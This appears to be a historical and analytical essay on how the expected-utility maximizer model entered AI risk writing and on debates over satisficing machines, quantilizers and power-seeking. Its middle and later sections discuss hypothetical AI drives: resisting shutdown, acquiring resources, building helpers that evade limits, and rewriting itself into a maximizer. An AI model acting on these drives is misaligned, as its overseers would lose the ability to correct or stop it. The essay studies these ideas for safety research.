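| Original | 0.5 × 0.5 = **0.25** | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Twice as fast | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.65 × 0.7 = **0.455** |

The first number in each product is the chance that the program finishes in time, and the second is its accuracy. The careful program reads more accurately, but the quick one is better on the original machine. The careful program is better on a machine twice as fast, so a designer has to know the machine's speed as well as the task to tell which program is best.

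The quick program just reads the zip code, without calculating utilities or comparing options. Russell and Subramanian note that an agent may explicitly represent the utility function but does not need to. "Bounded-optimal" thus describes how well a program does compared with alternative programs, not whether it maximizes anything itself.

A machine can also run several programs in turn and use the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence scored about 7 percent higher than the best single network at the most favorable rate of mail arrival.

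Simon's aspiration level even appears in one of their theorems. A designer who does not know how much time pressure a program will face can have the machine run the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight. In the simple model, a machine four times as fast that runs this series does at least as well at every moment as the original machine running a program designed for the actual time pressure. But if answers lose value with time and no deadline interrupts the machine, it needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an "aspiration level", the quality that the specially designed program would have reached, and have it stop at the first answer that good. The machine therefore satisfices over answers, using a standard that its designer has calculated.

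### Who does the optimizing?

Bounded optimality meets one of Simon's 1955 demands by treating the chooser's own limits as given. It also sets a standard that a real machine can satisfy, because at least one of the programs the machine can run must be the best or tied for the best.

Finding that program is difficult. Russell and Subramanian calculated that a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory could hold 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and said they could not yet identify the one that plays the best chess. The computer scientist Sanmay Das considers bounded optimality the right goal for designing agents, but points out that the design problem is itself typically intractable and that it is not obvious how a designer should decide which problems to expect. Simon had raised the same two objections to optimizing, and here they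 apply to the designer.

So bounded optimality mostly moves the optimizing from the agent to its designer. This is still useful because the designer may have years to work, while the agent may have seconds to decide, and one good program can make millions of decisions. The designer can also let the machine learn. Russell and Subramanian showed that if a learning method finds decision procedures close to the best of their size, and estimates their quality accurately, the finished agent will probably be close to the best possible.

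They also offered designers an easier target. A program is "asymptotically" bounded-optimal if, on hard enough problems, it would do at least as well as any rival if its own machine were faster by some fixed factor. They compared this with how computer scientists judge algorithms, where doubling the running time hardly matters. A designer who accepts any program in this class, rather than searching for the best one, is close to satisficing in Simon's sense.

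The designer still needs a utility function to define V, and Simon's jobseeker did not have one.

### The fourth edition's objection

In the fourth edition of their textbook (2020), Russell and Norvig criticized the approach they had taught for 25 years. They called it the "standard model", in which people give a machine a fully specified objective and the machine does its best to achieve it. This suits chess or finding the shortest route, where the objective comes with the task. The objective is much harder to state for a self-driving car. A car that put safety above everything would never leave the garage, and nobody has a complete formula for trading safety against progress toward the destination. A more capable machine may do more damage if its objective leaves something out.

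They proposed that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and should try to learn it. Suppose an assistant program has to book a flight for its owner. A cheap flight with long layovers is worth 10 to her if she cares only about price, and −20 if she minds the layovers. A direct flight is worth 4 either way. The program assigns a 70 percent probability to her caring only about price, and interrupting her with a question reduces the value of the result by 1.

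| Action | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Book the cheap flight | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 |
| Book the direct flight | 4 |
| Ask, then book | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 7.2 |

A program with the fixed objective of paying as little as possible books the cheap flight, while a program that is uncertain about its owner's preferences asks first, because asking has the highest expected value. The second program still maximizes expected utility, but the utility is its owner's, and it has only partial information about what that is.

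Russell and Norvig objected to fixed objectives but kept the maximizing. Their fourth edition still makes Simon's point about computation, that perfect rationality is not feasible in complex environments. But they treated limited computing power and mistaken objectives as separate problems, and did not offer satisficing as a remedy for mistaken objectives.

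## How the optimizer entered AI risk writing, 1965–2010

People worried about powerful machines with badly chosen objectives long before the 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. The AI risk tradition, which led to present alignment research, began in 1965 with an essay by I. J. Good, the statistician who wanted to account for the time and effort that deliberation takes. Most of its other founding texts date from 2000 to 2008. By then the typical machine in this literature maximized expected utility, but Good had not described his machine that way.

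### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

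Good expected the machine to be a large artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He gave it no utility function and did not try to predict how its successors would work, writing, "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good brought up expected utility in his discussion of perception. Someone who hears an unclear word could remember how likely it was to be each of several words, or could settle on one word and forget the sound. Settling on one word loses some information but leaves less to store and process. Good noted that the "principle of rationality" had been defined as advice to maximize expected utility, but added that one must also allow for the effort of handling information. He cited two of his own papers for this point, including the one from 1952.

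Good also described a search that stops at a threshold. An ideal library system would present documents in order of how likely each was to be the one the reader wanted. It might stop after ten documents, or once their probabilities added up to more than 0.95. If the first four had probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.04, the system would stop at the fourth, which would raise the total from 0.93 to 0.97. Good let these limits depend on the importance of the search and did not derive them from its costs and benefits.

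This resembles Simon's satisficer, but there is no sign that Good got the idea from Simon. Good's reference list, which covers only works he mentions in the text, includes Arthur Samuel's paper on a checkers program and Minsky's bibliography of AI, but nothing by Simon.

Good took expected utility from the Bayesian statistics he had helped to develop, and he gave a reason for modifying it. But he did not claim that an ultraintelligent machine would pursue some goal as far as possible. Later writers could have taken the idea of an intelligence explosion from his essay, but the idea of the machine as an optimizer must have come from somewhere else.

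### AIXI and a definition of intelligence

The German computer scientist Marcus Hutter was not writing about risk when he published his AIXI model in 2000, but the model gave people who were an exact picture of a perfectly intelligent agent. AIXI chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it has observed so far.
2. It gives each program a weight, which halves with every extra bit of the program's length, so that simple explanations count most.
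3. For every plan it could follow, it works out the total reward that each program predicts, then averages these rewards using the weights.
4. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest average, observes what happens, and starts again.

The first two steps come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and the last two from decision theory. No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can work out in every case what a program will eventually do. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for up to *t* steps, which takes about *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps for every action. With a limit of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, that is more than 10<sup>30</sup> × *t* steps.

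Hutter gave the agent a starting probability for every computable world, in place of the information that Simon's choosers lacked. He ignored limits on computing power because he wanted to define an ideal. He begins his abstract by stating that decision theory "formally solves the problem of rational agents in uncertain worlds" if the agent knows the true probabilities. He therefore took the maximizing from decision theory and added a new way to supply the probabilities.

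In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, turned the same mathematics into a definition. Intelligence, they wrote, measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The formula multiplies the agent's reward in each environment by a weight that is larger for simpler environments, and adds up the results. Suppose there were only three environments:

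| Environment | Length | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward | Better all-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Intelligence** | | | **0.50** | **0.61** | **0.79** |

An all-rounder scores higher than a specialist because it copes with more environments. But an all-rounder that could earn 0.9 everywhere and stops at 0.7 because that is good enough counts as less intelligent under the formula than one that keeps going. AIXI is defined so that it gets the highest possible score.

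But like bounded optimality, the formula scores results rather than methods. Simon could have accepted it as a measure and still recommended satisficing for every machine anyone could build.

Legg and Hutter published a collection of about 70 definitions of intelligence, including one from Newell and Simon, who expected appropriate behavior only "within some limits of speed and complexity". Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's definition was even closer to satisficing, since it required only that a system rapidly find "an adequate solution" in an immense search space. Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits on computing out of their own definition, but that choice about how to measure ability gives no reason to expect that powerful machines will maximize.

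### Friendly AI and the paperclip machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and published *Creating Friendly AI* the next year. The machine it describes has "supergoals", which it values for themselves, and subgoals, which it values only because it predicts that they will serve a supergoal. For example, a medical robot might fetch a drug to cure a patient. If it learned that the patient had already recovered, it would no longer value fetching the drug.

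Yudkowsky used Bayesian probability throughout. He proposed that the machine be uncertain about its supergoals and treat its programmers' statements as evidence about those goals. Russell and Norvig recommended something similar in their textbook nearly twenty years later.

Yudkowsky mainly argued against people who expected a machine to have human motives, such as resentment of its makers or a hunger for power. He replied that evolution had given people these motives and that a machine would not have them unless its design led to them. This is a good argument against copying human psychology, but it gives no reason to prefer a maximizer to a satisficer. The General Problem Solver had goals and subgoals but no human emotions and no utilities. Like Russell and Norvig, Yudkowsky argued against imitating people and adopted existing decision theory.

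The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the best-known example of a dangerous optimizer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. The example shows that a very capable machine could have a pointless goal, perhaps because its designers made a mistake.

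Bostrom's 2003 paperclip example works only if the goal has no natural stopping point. A satisficer in Simon's sense with the goal of making a million paperclips would make a million and stop. Bostrom discussed satisficing machines in 2014, but in 2003 he needed only one vivid possibility, so he did not have to show that powerful machines in general would maximize. His example is a reasonable warning about goals, but it is very weak evidence about how machines will pursue them.

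Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). One reviews the research on heuristics and biases, which Kahneman and Tversky began, and applies it to how people misjudge disasters. The chapter taught readers interested in AI risk to see departures from probability theory as errors.

The other chapter is about AI, and much of it again warns against imagining machines as people. Yudkowsky's example is old magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if an alien species would find her attractive. He also describes the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, his name for concluding that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build them. The conclusion doesn't follow, since the machine would also need a motive to build them.

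In this chapter Yudkowsky called an AI an "optimization process", by which he meant roughly something that can hit a small target in a very large space of possibilities. The Logic Theorist fits that description because it found a proof among an immense number of useless expressions. It stopped once it had found one, so an optimization process in this sense may be a satisficer, despite the name.

### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

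Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave a reason why machines of almost any design would end up as maximizers. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build a program that could improve itself. In the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he wrote that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. He explained the argument to a general audience in his *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) and made it again in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", and in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008. It has six steps:

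1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. If it can change its own software, a single improvement will help it in everything it does afterward, so it has a strong reason to look for improvements.
3. Its future versions will also change themselves. To make sure that they serve its present goals, it has to state those goals clearly. If the goals conflict, as when a robot wants to play both chess and checkers, it has to weigh them, and a utility function does this.
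4. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will drive in circles, using up time and fuel.
5. A system that examines itself will find such weaknesses and repair them.
6. By a theorem of economics, a system with none of these weaknesses behaves as if it maximizes expected utility.

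Omohundro then argued that such a machine would use its resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources and look for new ways to raise its utility. A chess robot, for example, would resist being switched off because it couldn't win games while off, and it might try to build a spaceship because most resources are in space.

The fifth step is meant to explain why machines would differ from people and animals. Omohundro once saw a bird attack its reflection in a car's bumper for hours, and it came back every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had never met shiny bumpers. A self-improving machine could look for its own weaknesses before anything exposed them. Omohundro therefore thought economic theory would describe machines much better than it describes people, who he acknowledged do not fit it.

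He also saw a problem with relying on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since a machine that has developed in some complicated way need not obey them. He argued instead that breaking them would leave the machine worse off. This argument has force because someone who has never heard of expected utility can see that driving in circles is a waste.

### What the argument assumes about the starting system

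The first step already describes a kind of optimizer, because a system that takes the actions "most likely" to achieve its goal is maximizing a probability. In the 2007 talk, Omohundro listed the parts of a rational decision, ending with the choice of the action most likely to meet one's goals, and said it was "hard to see how you could do anything different". Simon had described an alternative in 1955, in which a decision maker accepts an option that is good enough.

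Suppose a chess program is a satisficer in Simon's sense. Its goal is to win 60 of every 100 games, and it is winning 65. Winning 70 would be no better, so the program has no reason to look for improvements, and the second step no longer applies. If it fell to 55, it would search for a repair and accept the first one that brought it back to 60. The fourth step does not apply either, because the program grades outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and so has no circular preferences.

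Omohundro could find a partial answer in Simon's own theory. Aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find, so a program that kept succeeding might raise its target to 70 games and then 80. It would then keep improving itself as long as improvement was easy. But this depends on how its designers let the target change, and they could keep it constant.

"The Basic AI Drives" adds two arguments about self-modification. The first is that if a system already maximizes expected utility, any change that makes it stop maximizing will look bad by its own standard. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't apply to a system that does not yet maximize. The second is that if an irrational system has a part that weighs consequences in a roughly rational way, that part will try to extend its influence, so the system should mostly become more rational. This argument also requires the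 system to contain something like a maximizer from the start.

Omohundro came closest to discussing a machine that stops at a good-enough result when he considered goals with built-in limits. In the 2007 talk he suggested limiting the resources a machine may use, but warned that it would still have an incentive to get more. In the 2008 paper he wrote that a robot with a time limit in its utility function might build helpers that had no time limit. In both cases he was describing a maximizer that looks for a way around its limits. Neither talk mentions Simon or satisficing, and none of the paper's fourteen references is by Simon.

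Omohundro did consider the limits of computing power. He said a machine would remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive", and added that real systems can only approximate rational behavior and will concentrate their computing where it matters most. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), he gave a formula for the amount of computation required. If a system has S possible observations and A possible actions at each of N steps, calculating the best action in a straightforward way takes about N × S<sup>N</sup> × A<sup>N</sup> operations. If N, S and A are all ten, that is 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which would take a computer more than 30,000 years at a billion operations a second. He argued that as machines become more powerful, their designs will progress from simple reflexes through learning and deliberation toward full rationality,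 and that the dangerous drives will appear well before full rationality is reached.

I. J. Good understood bounded rationality to mean that the machine maximizes as well as its resources allow. A satisficer, by contrast, may use a faster computer only to reach its standard sooner.

### Would a machine want to become rational?

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later divided Omohundro's thesis into two claims in *AI prediction case study 5*. They thought he had given strong evidence that a machine of ordinary design could develop these drives, but needed further assumptions to show that it very probably would. They cited Simon's 1955 article for the point that real agents can achieve only bounded rationality, and so gain only some of the benefits of being rational. They used Simon's work on the limits of calculation, but not his idea of settling for an option that is good enough.

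They also argued that becoming a maximizer carries its own risk, because a maximizer sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out. For example, a library robot might learn to look after books, keep the noise down and be patient with children. If it then writes itself a utility function that mentions only books, later versions will stop being patient whenever that saves a book.

Omohundro had pointed to the opposite danger, that goals nobody has written down may be lost in the next modification. An arsonist, for example, might turn a machine that loves books into one that burns them. Writing its goals down helps a machine protect them, but endangers any it leaves out. A machine that doubts whether it understands its own goals therefore has a good reason to wait before writing them down, and Omohundro's argument is strongest for a machine that is already certain of its goals.

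The losses from inconsistency also depend on who is around to exploit it. Armstrong and colleagues noted that people overpay for extended warranties but seldom lose money to the same trick repeatedly. A machine that lost only small amounts would be under little pressure to change unless it had many clever competitors.

They offered people as another counterexample, since many of us make no effort to become more rational. Readers of the post replied that someone who gives up some learning for pleasure is only trading a means for an end, which a maximizer would do too. The reply is fair, but if we can explain every choice this way, we can't use the claim that an agent maximizes to predict what it will do.

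Omohundro made a better case for the optimizer model than the other founding writers did. By the time he adopted it, he had named rival kinds of agent, including people, animals and machines with inconsistent preferences, and given a reason against them. His reason supports the assumption that an agent's preferences are consistent, but not the assumption he inherited that an agent always wants more of what it values. An agent can have consistent preferences without always wanting more.

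### Where the model came from

Citations document several routes by which the optimizer model entered AI risk writing. They are better evidence of influence than resemblance is, because two authors can easily reach similar ideas separately.

| Route | Documented use | What the authors took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Omohundro's 2007 talk credits von Neumann, Morgenstern, Savage, Anscombe and Aumann. His 2008 paper cites a graduate textbook, *Microeconomic Theory*. | The definition of a rational agent |
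| Heuristics and biases | The 2008 paper cites collections on human judgment and behavioral economics. Yudkowsky's chapter reviews the field. | Evidence that people are irrational |
| Bayesian statistics | Good cites his own work. Yudkowsky's 2001 book uses Bayesian probability. | Rules for changing beliefs |
| AI textbooks | The 2008 paper cites the second edition of Russell and Norvig. | A survey of ways to build AI |

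The last row is surprising because Omohundro's agent closely resembles the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook, yet he cited the book only for the variety of designs that researchers had tried. He cited the economists for the rational agent. The textbook may still have made his model seem natural to readers trained in AI, but this is a guess based on the resemblance. The edition he cited also mentions Simon's work on satisficing, so he could have found the alternative there, though the citation does not show that he read those pages.

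The people involved also knew one another's work. Omohundro sat on the advisory board of Yudkowsky's institute, and in his 2008 paper he thanked Yudkowsky, Legg and Nils Nilsson, a co-inventor of A\*, among many others. In the 2007 talk he quoted Good on the intelligence explosion and said that Yudkowsky had mentioned the same passage. The quotation ends just before Good's condition that the machine be docile, and it does not include Good's remarks on the cost of thinking.

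Later writers took up Omohundro's argument. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* credits him with the example of the traveler who goes in circles, though in its version the traveler pays for taxis. Others simply adopted the result. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which appeared soon after this period, explains in a note that by an advanced AI's goal system it means one "realized by a utility function". The note cites two recent papers on AI design to support this choice and sets aside the reinforcement-learning agents of the day because they might tamper with their own rewards and never become superintelligent.

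## Arguments about satisficing machines, 2009–2022

Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that a self-improving machine would become a maximizer, but he did not discuss machines that settle for a good-enough result. Other writers on AI risk discussed them between 2009 and 2022, and most concluded that settling for less would not make a powerful machine safe. They usually had in mind a later kind of satisficer than Simon's, with a threshold on expected utility and no limit on how many plans it could compare.

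Few people took part in this discussion. LessWrong's *Satisficer* tag page lists 17 posts from 2011 to 2024. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote five of the first six.

### Machines that stop

In the video essay *Stopping Superintelligence* (2009), Tim Tyler asked whether engineers could build a utility maximizer that switches itself off when it has finished a task. Omohundro had said that even a small doubt about whether to stop would keep such a machine running, because it would lose so much utility by stopping by mistake. Tyler replied that the designers decide how much utility the machine gets from being off, and that it has little reason to resist switching off if they keep this equal to the utility it expects from staying on.

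Tyler found it harder to say what has to stop. A machine can build helpers or hire contractors, and they may continue its work after it has switched itself off. He suggested that it count its helpers as parts of itself and shut them down too. Designers also have to decide how far into the future the machine's goals should extend. A machine with goals for the world after it stops has a reason to leave helpers behind, while one whose goals end in 2100 has no reason to avoid pollution that will do its damage in 2101. Tyler still thought engineers could avoid most of the danger if people regularly switched the machine off and inspected it.

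### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered a machine whose goal is to bring its expected utility up to a set level. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is nine. It can stop when it assigns a 90 percent probability to having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It need not turn the universe into paperclips or keep counting the ones it has.

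But a machine that can rewrite itself, Armstrong argued, has a very easy way to reach the target, which is to become a maximizer. If E stands for an expected value and U for the machine's utility, then

E(U if it becomes a maximizer) ≥ E(U if it stays a satisficer)

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Armstrong allowed an exception for cases where others punish maximizers. If a satisficer has a complicated plan for reaching its target, it can carry out the plan or rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the plan to its new self. Armstrong thought rewriting itself would be easier than carrying out the plan when the rewrite is simple. He concluded that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless their programmers can reliably rule out this kind of self-modification.

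The inequality implies that becoming a maximizer would be good enough whenever staying a satisficer would be. But this kind of satisficer accepts anything good enough, so the inequality is not a reason for it to rewrite itself rather than make the paperclips. Armstrong's point about ease is meant to supply that reason. However, the new maximizer still has to make the paperclips, so rewriting saves effort only if the machine has not yet worked out a plan and can leave the planning to its successor.

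A reader asked why a satisficer that already expected to reach its target would change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would be enough to satisfy the requirement, while remaining a satisficer might not be. If remaining one were always enough, he added, the machine would be content forever and never get anything done. This reply equates remaining a satisficer with doing nothing. A machine that plans to run its factory tomorrow, and expects nine paperclips from it, has met its threshold without rewriting itself. It still has to run the factory, because its expectation would fall if it didn't.

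Participants also considered requiring that the machine's expected utility never fall below the threshold once it had reached it. One objected that the machine would then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since its expectation cannot fall if it receives no new information.

Tyler offered a version of the argument that doesn't depend on what the satisficer wants to become. Building a maximizing helper is often a simple and effective way to reach a modest goal, and the helper may keep going after the satisficer has stopped. Forbidding the satisficer to rewrite itself would not prevent this. Armstrong's conclusion is therefore more plausible as a warning about what a satisficer might do than as a claim about what it wants.

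### The game show

A reader called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to rewrite itself. The satisficer, Sally, wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show, which starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she turns them down.

Sally knows that if she wins the toss she will accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected prize is therefore

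½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

A maximizer would wait for the ten, so its expected prize is

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Before the toss, then, Sally falls short of her target if she stays a satisficer and meets it if she becomes a maximizer. Armstrong added the case to his post as an example where rewriting herself was the only good strategy.

The case depends heavily on her target:

| Sally's target | If offered nine | Expected prize as a satisficer | Would becoming a maximizer help? |
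|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 or less | Accepts | 8.5 | No, she is already satisfied |
| Above 8.5, up to 9 | Accepts | 8.5 | Yes |
| Above 9 | Refuses, gets ten | 9 | No, a maximizer does no better |

Even with a target of nine, she doesn't have to become a maximizer. She could raise her target to ten, which would make her refuse the first offer. Or she could decide before the toss to refuse it, and keep to that decision. Some decision theorists recommend choosing a whole strategy in advance, and Armstrong inferred that a satisficer which did so would behave like a maximizer. Another reader replied that it would behave like one only when no other strategy met the threshold. With a target of 8.5, for instance, she could plan either to accept or to refuse the nine.

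The game show therefore shows that a satisficer can miss a reachable target if it applies its threshold to each decision separately. It can fix this flaw by planning ahead, which doesn't require maximizing.

### Expected paperclips and capped paperclips

Several readers thought Armstrong had defined the satisficer badly. They would have capped the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing, and let the machine maximize that. The two designs treat gambles very differently:

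| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected value with a cap of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | 9 |
| A 90% chance of ten | 9 | 8.1 |
| A 1% chance of 1,000 | 10 | 0.09 |

Armstrong's satisficer accepts any of these options, but the capped machine takes only the first, which is closer to what most people would call being satisfied with nine. The capped machine also would not turn itself into an ordinary paperclip maximizer, because the maximizer would choose the 1 percent gamble.

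Armstrong replied that a machine with capped utility is already a maximizer, and that the remaining dispute was only about words. He was right about the definition, but the two designs fail in different ways. His satisficer may take a wild gamble, while the capped machine may count its nine paperclips forever to make sure they exist.

Simon's 1953 RAND paper had included both a threshold like Armstrong's and a stricter rule that applied to every possible outcome and would exclude the gambles in the table.

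### Bostrom's paperclip factory

Armstrong's post thanks Nick Bostrom, who discussed satisficing three years later in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's 2003 paperclip example had depended on a goal with no stopping point, but in the book he argued that adding one might not help.

Suppose a machine's goal is to make at least one million paperclips. A sensible machine never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, since it may have miscounted or misremembered. If it sees a one-in-a-million chance that it has failed, and making more paperclips would halve that chance, it gains a little by continuing. Changing the goal to exactly one million, or to anywhere between 999,000 and 1,001,000, doesn't remove the problem, because the machine could still recount and inspect its paperclips, or build more computers to think about how it might have gone wrong.

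All these machines maximize the probability of reaching a limited goal, so the argument is about limited goals, not satisficing. It also assumes that continuing uses nothing the machine values. If each recount used electricity that the machine valued more than a tiny improvement in its odds, the machine would stop recounting. Bostrom allowed for exceptions of this kind, such as goals that penalize plans with very wide effects.

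He then considered a machine that searches for a plan and stops at the first one with at least a 95 percent chance of success. It could find a plan to build one factory, make its million paperclips and halt. But it might first find the plan of doing whatever makes success most likely, correctly estimate that this passes the 95 percent test, and carry it out, with a result as bad as a maximizer's.

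Bostrom was describing a possibility, and he gave no reason to think that a satisficing machine would usually start with the most extreme plan. Finding the plan most likely to succeed is normally much harder than finding one that is good enough. As in Armstrong's argument, the danger comes from a shortcut in which the machine adopts "maximize the probability" as its plan before working out what that involves. Bostrom said there might be better ways to build a satisficer, and concluded only that a plan that seems natural to us may not seem natural to a superintelligence.

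In *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a LessWrong reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant used Simon's work to argue against the optimizer model. The participant cited Simon's finding that people satisfice and Omohundro's point that the computing needed to optimize grows explosively, concluded that a sensibly designed mind would not combine everything it cares about into one function, and asked people to drop the paperclip maximizers. Another replied that human minds are messy products of evolution, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could simply give it a utility function. This reply doesn't address the point about computing, because a machine may be unable to find the plan that maximizes its utility function even if the function takes only one line to write.

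### What a threshold leaves open

In March 2015 Armstrong wrote that the real problem with satisficers is that their behavior is undefined, rather than that they have an incentive to become maximizers. His example was a machine that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can make one paperclip by pressing a button. It could meet that threshold by just pressing the button, but also by first turning the universe into cream cheese, or itself into a maximizer of almost anything, and then pressing it.

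Armstrong pointed out that nothing in the definition of a satisficer makes it do the minimum and leave the rest of the world alone, as people imagine it would. Designers would have to add this themselves. In *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) tried to do so through the reactions of other machines. A machine that cares almost entirely about something else should be willing to let the satisficer exist, and it would not be willing if the satisficer disrupted the world. The computer scientist Jessica Taylor commented that whoever built the satisficer would then push its goal close to the maximum while barely affecting the other machine's goal, and she questioned whether that was safe.

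Armstrong was now using "satisficer" to mean a machine that has little effect on anything outside its task. Simon's theory doesn't require this of a satisficer. For example, a chess player who takes the first good move she finds may still beat her opponent decisively.

In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong partly answered his earlier title with a machine whose goal is to keep its expected utility between two bounds. Suppose it will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and must pick one as its payoff. Always taking the larger number would average 2/3, and picking blindly would average 1/2. If its bounds are 0.49 and 0.51, it can pick blindly but can't become a maximizer, because its expected payoff would then be too high. Armstrong did not consider this machine directly useful, and he noted that it might still turn itself into a maximizer of something else, such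 as the chance of landing between its bounds.

### Quantilizers

Taylor proposed a machine that chooses at random from the better part of a familiar set of actions. She worked at the institute that Yudkowsky had helped found, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and presented the idea at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a formal version of satisficing.

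A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top part, such as the best 1 percent, and picks one at random according to the original weights. It therefore does better than a typical person by its own measure, but avoids most of the strange actions a maximizer might find.

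Suppose factory managers are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans. One plan does 1,000 units of harm that the utility function leaves out, and the rest do none. In the worst case, the harmful plan also has the highest expected utility.

| Machine | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a random manager | 1/1,000 | 1 |
| Picks from the top 10% | 1/100 | 10 |
| Picks from the top 1% | 1/10 | 100 |
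| Takes the best plan | 1 | 1,000 |

Taylor proved that this pattern is general. A machine that picks from a top fraction q of the distribution can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was originally, so

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the original distribution

For the top 1 percent, the limit is 100 times. The proof does not require anyone to know which actions are harmful. A maximizer has no such limit, because it may be certain to take an action that people would almost never take. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that if designers cap how much likelier the machine may make any action, no other rule achieves more expected utility than quantilizing.

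MIRI also answered Armstrong's objection by noting that turning into a maximizer can be a good way to meet a threshold but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would launch a maximizer in one plan out of a million, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1 percent of plans would launch one at most once in 10,000 plans. The protection is weaker if people often hand decisions to optimizing software.

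Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do poorly when they make repeated choices. If a disaster takes three unusual steps, each of which a person would take once in 1,000 opportunities, a person would take all three with a probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer that chose each step separately from the top 1 percent could make each step up to 100 times as likely. It could then take each step with a probability of 1/10 and all three with a probability of 1/1,000, which is a million times the person's probability. The method also depends on the original distribution being fairly safe, because a quantilizer can multiply that distribution's expected harm by up to 100.

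### Counting outcomes

In November 2021 Alexander Turner argued that satisficers tend to seek power. He and his colleagues had already proved that for most reward functions, in certain environments, the best policy keeps the agent's options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended that result to many agents that do not optimize.

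Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in every possible order, and compare a maximizer with a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 5:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Satisficer's chance of survival |
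|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survives | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survives | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survives | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survives | 1 |

The maximizer survives in four of the six cases, and the satisficer also survives two thirds of the time on average. Turner and Tadepalli call such agents "retargetable" because changing their utility function can redirect them from one outcome to another. If a utility function sends the maximizer to the ghost, swapping the ghost's utility with either fruit's gives one that keeps it alive. There are two fruits, so twice as many of these utility functions lead to survival. Turner concluded that alignment is hard because any procedure that depends only on expected utility is so easy to point at the wrong target, not because machines maximize too hard.

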